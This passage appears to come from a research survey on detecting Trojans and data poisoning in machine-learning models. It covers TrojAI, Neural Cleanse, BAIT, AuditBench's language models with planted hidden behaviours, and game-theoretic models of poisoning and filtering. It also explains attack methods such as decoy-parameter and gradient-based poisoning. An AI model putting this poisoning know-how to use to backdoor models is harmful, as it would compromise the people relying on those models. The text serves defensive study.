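Researchers usually test a detector on Trojans they planted themselves, so they can easily assume the right kind of target. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set up the TrojAI programme to test detectors on models that others had prepared. It announced the programme in 2019, began work in 2020 and added research on removing Trojans in 2022. NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The programme concentrated on finished models, as a buyer would receive them.

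Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, distinguish two main approaches to detection. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and the defender doesn't have to specify a target, but it works best on small models and when other models are available for comparison. In large models the traces of a Trojan become statistically insignificant. *Trigger inversion*, the approach of *Neural Cleanse*, takes much more computation. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, especially as the models grew larger.

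Methods that worked on one kind of model often failed on another. The general idea might carry over from images to text, but the teams had to do much work to adapt it.

The programme also found that models often develop "natural Trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted, like the tennis ball's effect on ordinary ImageNet models. A detector that searches for shortcuts can flag these too. *Neural Cleanse* argued that the 23 extra names it flagged were still useful warnings, because those names were easier to reach than the others. That is reasonable if the defender wants to repair the model, but such flags are a poor basis for accusing the supplier or estimating what an attacker wanted, since there may have been no attacker.

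Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. Yet BAIT had a perfect score in the programme's nineteenth round, which tested language models. The two results are compatible. Shen and colleagues tested 12 models from that round, and in the poisoned ones both the trigger and the target were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. BAIT's assumption of a fixed target sentence was correct for all of them, but an attacker need not choose such a target.

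### From a target to a purpose

Some researchers ask for a description of what the model has been trained to do, rather than a trigger or an exact output. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent questions a model over several turns, can use various tools to examine it, and must then name the hidden behaviour. Agents were most successful with tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs.

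An agent that discovers a secret loyalty gets closer to the attacker's purpose than one that recovers a sentence, because it learns which outcomes the model favours across many conversations, including ones it never tried. It does not learn who planted the loyalty or how much they expected to gain. The researchers can check an agent's answer on the benchmark because they chose the behaviour, but an investigator of a real attack has nothing to check the answer against.

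| Method | Assumption about the target | What the defender recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | None directly, but works best with comparable reference models | Yes or no |
| *ICLScan* | The defender already knows it | Yes or no |
| *Neural Cleanse* | One label for every input | Yes or no, the target label, and a trigger that may differ from the attacker's |
| BAIT | Nearly the same sentence each time | Yes or no, and an approximate target |
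| Microsoft's scanner | In the final step, a fixed text or insecure code | Yes or no, a working trigger, and the behaviour it causes |
| *AuditBench* agents | A behaviour that they can describe in words | A description of the behaviour |

Like the investigator who found the yellow square, a defender who recovers a trigger or target still doesn't know how the attacker planned to use the trojan, what they stood to gain, or whether they wanted to stay unnoticed.

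The Trojans a scanner catches are not a representative sample, so a defender who uses past detections to learn attackers' objectives may be misled. Suppose half of all Trojans send every input to one target class, and half affect only one class of input. If a scanner catches 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second, the first kind will make up 75% of those it catches. The defender would then overestimate how common that kind is and might see little reason to look for others.

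## When is defence against data poisoning a zero-sum game?

The designer of a scanner has to guess what an attacker wants from a model. Many researchers who study poisoning as a game avoid guessing by assuming that the attacker wants exactly what the defender wants to prevent, which makes the game zero-sum. They mostly study availability attacks, where the attacker wants a classifier to make as many mistakes as possible. Even for these attacks, whether the game is zero-sum depends on who counts as the defender and what each side counts as a loss.

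### The attacker's two-level problem

An attacker who poisons training data can influence the model's weights only through the developer's training algorithm. Write $D$ for the genuine training data, $P$ for the poisoned examples, and $L$ for the training loss, the measure of error that the algorithm tries to reduce. Ou states the attacker's problem in a form that goes back to Mei and Zhu in 2015:

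$$\max_{P}\; O_A(V, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} L(D \cup P,\, w).$$

The lower level is training, which finds the weights $w^*$ with the smallest loss on all the examples, genuine and poisoned. At the upper level, the attacker chooses $P$ to maximise an objective $O_A$, measured on a set of examples $V$. If $V$ is a sample of everyone's email and $O_A$ is the error rate, the attacker wants a spam filter that is bad in general. If $V$ contains only the attacker's own messages, the attacker wants those to get through.

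Each change to $P$ changes $w^*$, so an attacker would have to retrain the model to find out the change's exact effect. Finding the best $P$ is generally infeasible, so attackers use approximations.

The only defender in this formula is the training algorithm, which minimises $L$, while the attacker maximises $O_A$. These are different functions, so the problem as written isn't zero-sum.

### Giving both players the same loss

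In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied the most damage that any poisoning attack could do against a given defence. Their defender discards outliers, such as examples too far from the centre of their class, and trains on the rest. The defender wants a low test loss, which is the average loss on new examples from the same source as the genuine data, and the attacker wants a high one.

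That is already a zero-sum game, but it is hard to solve, because the training algorithm cannot see the test loss and minimises the training loss instead. Steinhardt and colleagues made three approximations:

1. They replaced the test loss with the average loss on the genuine training data. The two are close if there is plenty of data and the model doesn't overfit.
2. They added the loss on the poisoned examples. A loss is never negative, so this can only make the total larger.
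3. They assumed that the defender trains on all the genuine examples, including any that the filter would discard.

Both players then care about the same quantity. If $F$ is the set of examples that the filter accepts and $n$ is the number of genuine examples, the worst case is approximately

$$\max_{P \subseteq F}\; \min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n} L(D \cup P,\, w),$$

where $L$ is now the sum of the losses on the individual examples. For simple models, a computer can solve this by repeatedly finding the acceptable example with the highest loss and adjusting the model to fit it better. The procedure gives an upper limit on the loss, and the examples it finds along the way form an attack that often comes close to that limit.

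Steinhardt and colleagues tested this on support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a flat boundary. They first gave the filter the true centre of each class. On pictures of handwritten ones and sevens, they could certify a test error of at most 7%, even after the attacker added 30% poisoned data. Film reviews were much easier to attack, as 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

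If the approximations hold, the 7% limit applies whatever the attacker wants, because it covers every set of poisoned examples the attacker could add. A defender who only wants a guarantee about average test error can therefore assume the attacker is trying to maximise that error, even if the attacker has a different goal.

The same approximations are a less reliable guide to what a strong attack looks like. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), the same researchers again describe poisoning as a zero-sum game in test error, but they find that maximising the training loss can produce a weak attack. The attacker may choose examples so strange that the model never fits them. Their high loss raises the total training loss, but the model remains accurate on everything else.

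For example, suppose an attacker can add 3% poisoned data and has two options. With the first, the model ignores the poison, and the average loss is 0.05 on genuine examples and 5 on poisoned ones. With the second, the model fits the poison, and the losses are 0.15 and 0.1. The totals, per genuine example, are

$$0.05 + 0.03 \times 5 = 0.20 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.15 + 0.03 \times 0.1 = 0.153.$$

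An attacker who maximises the training loss chooses the first option, although the second does three times as much damage on genuine examples.

Koh and colleagues corrected this with decoy parameters, the weights of a model that has a high test error but fits the training data reasonably well. They accepted only poisoned examples with a low loss under the decoy, because such examples pull the trained model towards it. They tested the attack on a spam filter for emails from the company Enron, against five ways of discarding outliers. With 3% poisoned data, the test error rose from 3% to at least 23.7% against all five. Without the decoy, one of the five defences, which discards examples with a high loss, kept the error down to 10.0% because it removed much of the poison that an attacker finds by maximising the training loss.

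### The objection that the losses differ

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, argue that poisoning is naturally a general-sum game. The learner minimises the loss on the training data, including the poison, while the attacker maximises the loss on separate data. They note that the zero-sum version replaces the attacker's objective with one that may not reflect the effect on test data.

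They therefore attacked the two-level problem directly, treating the attacker as the player who moves first in a commitment game. Write $f$ for the learner's training loss and $\ell$ for the loss that the attacker wants to increase. The poison affects $\ell$ only through the trained weights, so the attacker follows the gradient

$$-\,\nabla_{wP} f \cdot (\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1} \cdot \nabla_w \ell.$$

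The factor $\nabla_w \ell$ measures how the attacker's loss changes with the weights, and the rest of the expression measures how the trained weights would change if the poison changed slightly. The attacker can estimate the product without computing the large inverse matrix in full.

Lu and colleagues compared this attack with earlier ones on pictures of all ten handwritten digits, again with 3% poisoned data. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. A negative number means the poisoned model was more accurate than the clean one.

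| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Zero-sum with decoy parameters | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Earlier general-sum attack (back-gradient) | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Lu and colleagues' general-sum attack | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

The zero-sum attack worked on logistic regression, a simple model like an SVM, but was ineffective against the neural networks. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the zero-sum formulation. That can only be part of the explanation, because the back-gradient attack is also designed for the general-sum problem and did little better on the networks. The method that Steinhardt and colleagues used to solve the zero-sum problem is also guaranteed to work only when the loss is convex, and so has no misleading local minima. A neural network's loss is not convex.

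Koh and colleagues call poisoning zero-sum and Lu and colleagues call it general-sum, but they don't contradict each other because they mean different things by "the defender". Lu and colleagues mean the training algorithm, which minimises its training loss. Koh and colleagues mean the person who will use the model and wants a low test error. That person chooses a filter, and a fixed procedure then trains the model. If the attacker wants a high test error on the same examples, the attacker's and user's interests are exactly opposed, even though the training algorithm minimises something else.

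The condition that the attacker and defender care about the same examples can easily fail. Koh and colleagues mention an attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every page from one website. This attacker's test set contains only pages from that website, and the defender may not know which website it is. The defender presumably cares about other websites too, so a change that helps the attacker may hurt the defender very little or a great deal.

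### A game about a filter

*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) analyses the choice of filter as a game. The defender picks a radius $\theta$ and discards every training example further than $\theta$ from the centre of the data. The attacker has $N$ poisoned examples and chooses the number $n_i$ to place at each radius $r_i$.

Poisoned examples that survive give the attacker a gain $E$, which is larger the further out they are. The genuine examples that the filter discards cost the defender $\Gamma(\theta)$, which grows as the radius shrinks. Ou and Samavi add the two together:

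$$U(S, \theta) = \sum_{r_i \le \theta} E(r_i, n_i) + \Gamma(\theta),$$

where $S$ is the attacker's list of distances and numbers. The attacker receives $U$ and the defender loses it. In the later thesis, Ou justifies this by having the defender minimise whatever the attacker maximises.

The attacker acts before the defender filters, but Ou and Samavi treat their choices as simultaneous. Ou argues that the defender cannot tell from the contaminated data where the attacker put the poison, and the attacker cannot predict the filter radius the defender will choose.

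A fixed radius is rarely stable. The attacker's best reply is to put the poison just inside it, and the defender can then shrink the filter very slightly to remove all the poison and hardly any genuine data. Ou concludes that the game has an equilibrium in fixed choices only if poison stops being worthwhile for the attacker at exactly the distance where further filtering stops being worthwhile for the defender.

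The 2019 paper calls this coincidence very uncommon, but it may be less rare in practice. Ou's thesis applies the same analysis to several kinds of filter, and in four of the ten cases where it calculates a strategy, that strategy is a single threshold. One of these filters discards examples with a high loss under a model trained on clean data. On both of the thesis's datasets, it stopped nearly all the damage at one setting.

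A small version of the game, with two filters and two places for the poison, shows why mixing helps. Extreme points give the attacker 6 if the filter is wide and 0 if it is narrow, while modest points give 3 either way. The narrow filter also removes genuine data, which adds 2 to the defender's loss, while the wide filter adds nothing. Each cell shows the defender's total loss, which is the attacker's gain plus the loss from filtering.

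| | Wide filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Extreme points** | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| **Modest points** | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

As with the guard and the burglar, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender filters narrowly with probability $q$, the average loss is $6 - 4q$ against extreme points and $3 + 2q$ against modest ones. These are equal at $q = 1/2$, where the defender loses 4 on average whatever the attacker does. In equilibrium, the attacker uses extreme points a third of the time.

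With more radii, Ou and Samavi show that the defender's equilibrium mixture must make

$$E(r) \times P(\theta \ge r)$$

the same for every radius $r$ in the mixture. The second factor is the probability that a poisoned example at distance $r$ survives. If one radius offered the attacker less than another, the attacker would put nothing there, and the defender could widen that filter and keep more genuine data at no risk. In the small game, an extreme point is worth 6 and survives half the time, and a modest point is worth 3 and always survives.

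Their algorithm starts from a chosen number of radii, calculates the probabilities that satisfy this condition, and then adjusts the radii by gradient descent to reduce the defender's expected loss.

### Testing the mixture on spam

Ou and Samavi tested the method on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. They trained an SVM on 3,220 of them, tested it on the other 1,381, and let the attacker manipulate 20% of the training data. To estimate $E$ and $\Gamma$, they measured accuracy under single filters of different strengths, placing the poison just inside each one. The algorithm then produced the mixtures below. The figure for the best single filter comes from Ou's thesis.

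| Filters in the mixture | Share of the data that each removes | Probability of each | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 5.8%, 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 5.8%, 9.4%, 16.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.4% | 86.1% |

They tried up to five filters and found little change in accuracy after the third.

The gain over the best single filter is 1.3 percentage points, or about 18 of the 1,381 test emails. Some of that may come from a coarse search for the best single filter. The best single filters that Ou lists for this type of comparison all have strengths that are multiples of 10%, whereas the algorithm could choose any strength for the filters in a mixture. A single filter that removed 15% might have done better than the one that removed 20%.

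The probabilities are also hard to reconcile with the condition they should satisfy. In the two-filter mixture, poison at the 5.8% edge survives 51.2% of the time and poison at the 15.7% edge always survives, so poison at the 15.7% edge must do about 51% as much damage as poison at the 5.8% edge. The same calculation for the three-filter mixture gives 50% at the 9.4% edge and 33% at the 16.3% edge. The damage would have to stay level between 9.4% and 15.7%, then fall by about a third between 15.7% and 16.3%. At least one of the mixtures is probably some way from the true equilibrium.

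Ou's thesis adds tests of online learning, where a developer starts with clean data and retrains the model as new data arrive. Discarding all the new data would protect the model but make collecting them pointless, so Ou subtracted 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for each 1% of genuine data that the filter removed, and compared the adjusted scores. In the table, "distance" means a filter like the one above, and "PCA" means a filter that allows more variation in directions where the genuine data vary more. MNIST-17 consists of handwritten ones and sevens.

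| Filter and dataset | Reported score, mixture | Reported score, best single filter | Recalculated score, mixture | Recalculated score, best single filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, Spambase | 82.6% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 81.8% |
| Distance, MNIST-17 | 91.8% | 91.5% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| PCA, Spambase | 86.3% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| PCA, MNIST-17 | 96.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.5% |

The mixture has the higher reported score in every row. When the scores are recalculated by applying the 0.2-point penalty to the accuracy and the share of genuine data removed that the thesis gives for each case, the mixture scores higher in only two rows. Either the reported scores or the figures behind them contain mistakes, so these experiments are weak evidence that mixing helps in practice. The theoretical argument for mixing doesn't depend on these experiments.

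### Does the attacker gain from discarded data?

The payoff $U$ counts all of $\Gamma$, the harm done by the defender's own filter, as a gain for the attacker. Ou makes this assumption explicitly, reasoning that a model trained on fewer genuine examples depends more on the poison that survives.

The zero-sum assumption is plausible for an attacker who wants a spam filter to be unreliable, since a lost point of accuracy is worth the same to them whatever caused it. But a spammer who only wants their own messages delivered gains nothing if the filter gets worse at recognising other people's mail. The assumption is even less plausible in the online tests, because the penalty of 0.2 points represents the value the developer places on fresh data, which an attacker who wants classification errors has no reason to care about.

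In the simultaneous game, however, the assumption turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the attacker's payoff is $E(S,\theta) + k\,\Gamma(\theta)$, where $E(S,\theta)$ is the total gain from the surviving poison. With $k = 1$ the attacker values all the filter's damage, as Ou assumes, and with $k = 0$ the attacker ignores it. Let the defender use radius $\theta$ with probability $m(\theta)$. The difference between the attacker's average payoffs from two attacks $S$ and $S'$ is

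$$\sum_\theta m(\theta)\,\big[E(S,\theta) + k\,\Gamma(\theta) - E(S',\theta) - k\,\Gamma(\theta)\big] = \sum_\theta m(\theta)\,\big[E(S,\theta) - E(S',\theta)\big].$$

The terms in $k$ cancel because $\Gamma$ depends only on the defender's choice. Against any mixture of filters, the attacker therefore ranks the attacks in the same order for every value of $k$ and has the same best response. The defender's payoff is unchanged, so the equilibria are the same too.

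In the small game, the defender filters narrowly half the time and expects to lose 4 whether or not the attacker values the discarded data. The attacker gains 4 if $\Gamma$ counts towards its payoff and 3 if it doesn't. The game is general-sum when $\Gamma$ doesn't count, but the defender can play it as if it were zero-sum. This also holds if the defender commits to a mixture first, because the attacker's best response to each mixture is the same in both cases.

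It does matter if the attacker commits first. Suppose the attacker announces that the poison will be extreme points with probability $p$ and modest points otherwise. The defender then expects to lose $3 + 3p$ with the wide filter and $5 - 3p$ with the narrow one, so it chooses the wide filter if $p$ is below 1/3.

- **If $\Gamma$ counts**, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The most the attacker can get is 4, at $p = 1/3$, so committing brings no advantage.
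- **If $\Gamma$ doesn't count**, the attacker gains $3 + 3p$ from a wide filter but only $3(1-p)$ from a narrow one. By choosing $p$ just below 1/3, the attacker makes sure that the filter is wide and gains almost 4, compared with 3 in the simultaneous game.

The defender loses about 4 in both cases, although in the second the loss comes entirely from poison and none from discarded data. A defender who knows the attacker's odds can always limit the loss to 4 by choosing the better filter. In this game, a wrong assumption about $\Gamma$ would therefore mislead someone predicting the attacker's behaviour or profit, but it wouldn't increase the defender's loss.

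The cancellation holds only if the attacker cannot influence $\Gamma$. Koh and colleagues note that a clever attacker might place poison so that the filter discards particularly useful genuine examples, but their own attacks don't attempt this. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that poison can interfere with a filter. When the defender had to estimate the class centres from poisoned data, an attacker who added 30% poison raised the test error on ones and sevens to 40%, compared with a limit of 7% when the filter used the true centres. Ou and Samavi assume that the centre hardly moves, because the poison is a small share of the data and the defender can use a robust estimate such as the median. But the attacker in their experiment controlled 20% of the training data, which is not obviously a small share.

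Suppose that extreme points shift the centre. When the attacker uses them, the narrow filter discards more genuine data, which adds 4 to the defender's loss instead of 2. The defender's losses are now as follows.

| | Wide filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Extreme points** | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| **Modest points** | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

In equilibrium, the defender filters narrowly three-quarters of the time if the attacker values the discarded data, and half the time if the attacker doesn't. The defender expects to lose 4.5 in both equilibria, but now has to know which attacker they face to choose the equilibrium odds. A defender who filters narrowly half the time loses 5 if the attacker values the discarded data, because that attacker then does better with extreme points. Filtering narrowly three-quarters of the time limits the loss to 4.5 against either attacker.

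## Why does a Trojaning attacker not fit the zero-sum model?

The filter game is zero-sum because the defender minimises the attacker's objective, which Ou assumes is public in section 3.3 of the thesis. Ou concludes that the game is always zero-sum, but adds that it may not be if the defender doesn't know the attacker's objective and has to approximate it, as with a Trojaning attack. The value of any analysis would then depend heavily on how good the approximation is, and Ou leaves that case to future work.

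Ou is right that a Trojaning attack may not be a zero-sum game, but the defender's ignorance is not what makes the difference.

### The real game and the defender's model of it

Let $L_D$ be the defender's true loss from an outcome, $O_A$ the outcome's true value to the attacker, and $\hat{O}_A$ the approximated objective. The real game is zero-sum if $O_A = L_D$ for every outcome, regardless of who knows this. In the warehouse example, a burglar who is after the valuable goods plays a zero-sum game with the guard even if the guard doesn't know what the burglar wants. If a client is paying the burglar for the papers, the game is general-sum even if the guard knows about the contract.

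The defender's model is a different matter, because the defender decides which payoffs to put in it.

| | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real game | $-L_D$ | $O_A$ | Only if $O_A = L_D$ |
| Model that copies the estimate | $-\hat{O}_A$ | $\hat{O}_A$ | Always |
| Model that keeps the defender's own losses | $-L_D$ | $\hat{O}_A$ | Only if $\hat{O}_A = L_D$ |

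Ou writes that the defender will always minimise the attacker's objective. If the defender minimises an estimate of that objective, $\hat{O}_A$, the defender's model of the game is zero-sum by construction, however bad the estimate is. Ou may have meant that the attacker would still be maximising the true objective, $O_A$, so the two would no longer be pursuing exactly opposite goals. That is true, but the mismatch comes from the defender's wrong model and doesn't settle whether the underlying game is zero-sum.

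A defender who only minimizes the attacker's gain can do badly even with a perfect estimate of the attacker's objective. Suppose the guard knows that the burglar is after the papers in the south warehouse, and tries only to minimize the burglar's gain. The guard then stands north on a quarter of the nights, and the burglar expects to gain 3/4 at either warehouse. But the guard expects to lose 9/4 if the burglar goes north and 1/4 if the burglar goes south. The guard's expected loss therefore depends on a choice that makes no difference to the burglar, whereas the worst-case strategy would limit that loss to 3/4.

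### The attack that the thesis cites

For the remark, Ou cites the 2018 NDSS paper by Liu et al. on the Trojaning attack, not the other 2018 Liu paper in the thesis's bibliography. The attack is an awkward example for a game about filtering training data because it alters a finished model, so the user never has a poisoned dataset to filter. In the filter game, no radius would remove any poison, so the defender does best by not filtering.

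The remark fits better when the backdoor arrives through the training data, as with the poisoned web documents that Souly and colleagues studied. A trainer who collects such documents does choose what to discard, and also needs to know the attacker's objective, because Ou's algorithm requires the function $E$, the damage that a poisoned example does at each distance from the centre. For an availability attack, a defender can estimate $E$ by planting some poison and measuring how far test accuracy falls. A backdoor does damage only on triggered inputs, so the defender would first have to guess the trigger and the target.

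The other 2018 paper describes fine-pruning, a defence that removes some of a network's neurons and retrains the rest. Ou cites it in the thesis's conclusion, arguing that since effective defences against Trojaning attacks exist, the defender can approximate the attacker's objective. This doesn't follow, because a defence can work without estimating that objective. For example, the method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues works out an answer from other points on a line through the input.

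### What both sides want

In a zero-sum game, no outcome can be better for both players than another. A Trojaning attack does not fit this model because neither the attacker nor the user gains anything if the user throws the model away, and some other outcomes are better for both.

In the 2018 face attack, for example, smoothing the reconstructed pictures made the model more accurate and hardly changed the attack success rate. Given that the attack was going to happen, the user was better off with this model because it made fewer mistakes. The attacker was better off too, because a more accurate model is more likely to pass the user's tests. Publishing the attacker's objective would not change either preference.

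An attacker who wants a model to be unreliable for everyone shares no such interest with the user, so the zero-sum assumption fits availability attacks better.

A simple payoff function shows how far the shared interest extends. Suppose that a working model is worth $V$ to the user and that a Trojan with attack success rate $s$ does harm $hs$. If the user accepts the model, the user gets $V - hs$ and the attacker gets $s$. If the user rejects it, both get nothing. Both therefore prefer acceptance as long as

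$$s < \frac{V}{h}.$$

With $V = 1$ and $h = 5$, a Trojan that works 10% of the time leaves the user with 0.5, which is better than having no model, so the user and the attacker would both want the model accepted. A Trojan that works 90% of the time leaves the user with −3.5, so the user would want to reject the model while the attacker would still want it accepted.

The user and the attacker both want the model to be accurate. The user wants as much accuracy as possible, while the attacker only needs enough for the user to accept the model.

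### A zero-sum game with an accuracy threshold

Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic safeguarding*, built a backdoor game around this threshold. They describe high clean accuracy as a goal that the players share and the attack success rate as the point of conflict. A general-sum game would be harder to analyse, so they combined both goals in a single zero-sum payoff:

$$u_A = \begin{cases} \text{attack success rate} & \text{if clean accuracy is above a threshold} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad u_D = -u_A.$$

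Their experiments used a threshold of 90% for a network that recognises 99.07% of handwritten digits when nobody has attacked it. They chose a lower threshold than most researchers do, to capture a wider range of possible equilibria.

The attacker overlays a pattern on some of the training pictures of the digit 3 and leaves their labels alone. Later, the attacker overlays the same pattern on another digit so that the network will read it as a 3. If $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ the pattern and $\Delta$ its strength, the altered picture is

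$$\tilde{x} = (1-\Delta)\,x + \Delta\, x_t.$$

The defender tries to undo this before the network processes the picture. With an estimate $\hat{x}_t$ of the pattern and a chosen strength $\Delta_{\text{def}}$, the defender computes

$$\frac{x - \Delta_{\text{def}}\,\hat{x}_t}{1-\Delta_{\text{def}}}.$$

The defender doesn't know which pictures carry the trigger, so this step also changes ordinary pictures, and at high strength it can ruin them.

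Kallas and colleagues simulated the estimate by mixing the true pattern with random noise. The estimate improves when the attacker poisons more of the 3s or uses a stronger pattern. The attacker therefore faces a dilemma, because these changes help the network learn the trigger but also help the defender remove it.

The researchers solved three versions of the game, each with a wave pattern and with a ramp that gets steadily brighter across the picture. They also tried a mismatch, where the attacker uses the wave and the defender subtracts the ramp. The last three columns show the attacker's payoff at equilibrium.

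| Version | Attacker chooses | Defender chooses | Wave | Ramp | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum control | Trigger strength in training and in use | Strength of removal | 0 to 0.106 | 0 to 0.106 | 0 to 0.117 |
| Intermediate control | Also the share of 3s to poison | Strength of removal | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.119 |
| Maximum control | As in the intermediate version | Also the share of pictures to treat | 0.064 | 0.097 | 0.095 |

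(The paper prints the attacker's equilibrium payoffs as negative numbers, which its own formula rules out. They must be the defender's.)

The minimum-control row contains ranges because the researchers fixed the poisoned share of the 3s and solved a separate game for each of 11 values between 5% and 100%. When half of the 3s are poisoned and the trigger is the wave, the equilibrium is mixed. The attacker uses an extremely faint wave 91% of the time and a stronger one otherwise. The defender applies a weak correction (0.05) 72% of the time and the strongest one available (0.5) 27% of the time. In the intermediate version with the wave, the attacker usually poisons only 20% of the 3s. In the maximum version, each player spreads their choices over nine combinations. Kallas and colleagues conclude that neither player should always use their full power.

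Nearly all the nonzero payoffs are close to 0.1, and the Trojan is probably not the main reason. When half of the 3s were poisoned with the wave, the network classified 11.5% of the triggered test pictures as 3s at equilibrium, and Kallas and colleagues count these as successful attacks. But the network also classified 95.7% of the triggered pictures correctly, so at most 4.3% can have been mistakes. The rest of the "successes" must have been genuine 3s, which make up about a tenth of the dataset, so a network without a Trojan would also give the attacker a payoff of about 0.1. The paper's definition of the success rate excludes pictures that already belong to the target class, but these figures are incompatible with that definition.

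### When rejecting a model costs nothing

The defender's payoff in these games is never above 0, and it is exactly 0 when the model is below the accuracy threshold. A defender who could refuse every model would therefore never do worse by refusing than by accepting one.

Kallas and colleagues don't give the defender this option directly, but the defender can achieve the same result by correcting the pictures so strongly that the network fails the accuracy test. This happened at equilibrium in 11 of the 33 minimum-control games.

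With the wave and 5% of the 3s poisoned, for example, the attacker uses the faintest trigger allowed and the defender applies the strongest correction. Accuracy falls to 81%, and Kallas and colleagues recommend that the defender not deploy the model. When all the 3s are poisoned, accuracy falls to 86%. They call this a win for the defender, although they acknowledge that the defender's correction degraded the model. In one of the ramp games, the corrected network recognised only 7.8% of ordinary digits, which is worse than guessing, but the defender still received the best possible payoff.

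The defender's apparent success in the maximum-control game with the wave has a similar explanation. The average attack success rate there was 0.108, about the same as in the other games, but the attacker's payoff was only 0.064. If the success rate was similar whether or not the model passed the accuracy test, the model must have failed it about 40% of the time.

A real user who rejects a digit-reading model loses the use of it. Once the user's payoff includes the value $V$ of a working model, rejecting a model with a weak enough Trojan hurts both the user and the attacker, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The accuracy threshold represents the attacker's reason to want an accurate model but leaves out the user's.

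Kallas and colleagues acknowledge that a zero-sum model doesn't fully capture situations in which both sides lose, such as when a defence degrades the whole system, and that a defender's success isn't necessarily the attacker's failure. They also left out the cost of attacking and defending. They present the zero-sum game as a foundation and plan to study general-sum versions.

### Two games about federated learning

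In *federated learning*, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and share only the resulting changes, which are combined into one model. A malicious participant can plant a backdoor in the shared model by training on poisoned data.

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, modelled this as a zero-sum game between the attacker and the server that combines the changes. The server gives less weight to participants whose changes look unusual or whose past behaviour was suspicious. It chooses a sensitivity $\lambda$, and the attacker chooses the share $\rho$ of a participant's data to poison. Apart from a constant factor, the attacker's gain from one participant is approximately

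$$(R+\theta)\,\rho - \lambda\rho^2,$$

where $R$ is the participant's reputation and $\theta$ is a constant. More poison strengthens the backdoor but also makes the participant look more suspicious. The attacker does best with $\rho = (R+\theta)/2\lambda$ (or by poisoning everything, if that is more than 1) and then gains $(R+\theta)^2/4\lambda$.

Suppose that $R + \theta = 1$. Raising the sensitivity $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 reduces the share of the data that the attacker poisons from a half to a quarter, and reduces the attacker's gain from 1/4 to 1/8. The server's payoff is minus the attacker's gain, so the server always does best with the highest sensitivity available.

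In practice, a very sensitive server also penalises honest participants whose data are unusual, and the shared model learns less from them. Wehbi and colleagues recognise this danger but leave it out of the server's payoff. Instead, they cap the sensitivity by hand, at 1 in their experiments, so the decision that matters most to the server's users is made outside the game.

A small change would bring it inside. If each unit of sensitivity costs the server $c$ in lost contributions from honest participants, the server's total loss in the example is

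$$\frac{1}{4\lambda} + c\lambda,$$

which is smallest at $\lambda = 1/(2\sqrt{c})$. A maximum of 1 is then the right choice only if $c$ happens to be 1/4. As with the discarded data in the filter game, this cost depends only on the defender's choice, so the attacker's best response to a given sensitivity stays the same.

Wehbi and colleagues tested their defence on German and Belgian traffic signs with up to 30% malicious participants. They report final attack success rates between 1.1% and 11%, compared with 24% to 76% for two other defences. However, in a separate comparison of settings on the German signs, the setting they adopted had an attack success rate of 16%. Accuracy on clean signs was about 95% to 98%, roughly the same as without a defence, so leaving accuracy out of the payoff did little harm at the sensitivity they chose. The omission would matter more if someone followed the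 game's solution and raised the maximum sensitivity.

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, made their game general-sum by penalising both players for acting. Vehicles jointly train a model to recognise false safety messages, and the attacker poisons it so that false messages with certain extreme values pass as genuine. This isn't strictly a Trojaning attack, because the model doesn't learn a trigger. The researchers left clean accuracy out of the defender's payoff because their defence barely affected it, so their game is general-sum because of the penalties, not because both players want an accurate model.

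Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time without the defence and 20% of the time with it. Also suppose that attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.5 and defending lowers the defender's by 0.3. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defend** | −0.5, −0.3 | −0.3, 0 |
| **Don't defend** | −0.8, 0.3 | 0, 0 |

The attacker and the defender are both better off when neither acts than when both do, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. In equilibrium, each acts half the time, and the defender loses 0.4 on average.

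The defender's best plan depends on the attacker's costs as well as the attack's success rate. If attacking cost more than 0.8, nobody would attack and the defender could save the cost of defending. If it cost less than 0.2, the attacker would always attack and the defender should always defend. Sagduyu and colleagues treat the attacker's cost as a known number, but a real defender would have to estimate it.

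### Backdoors in a sequence of decisions

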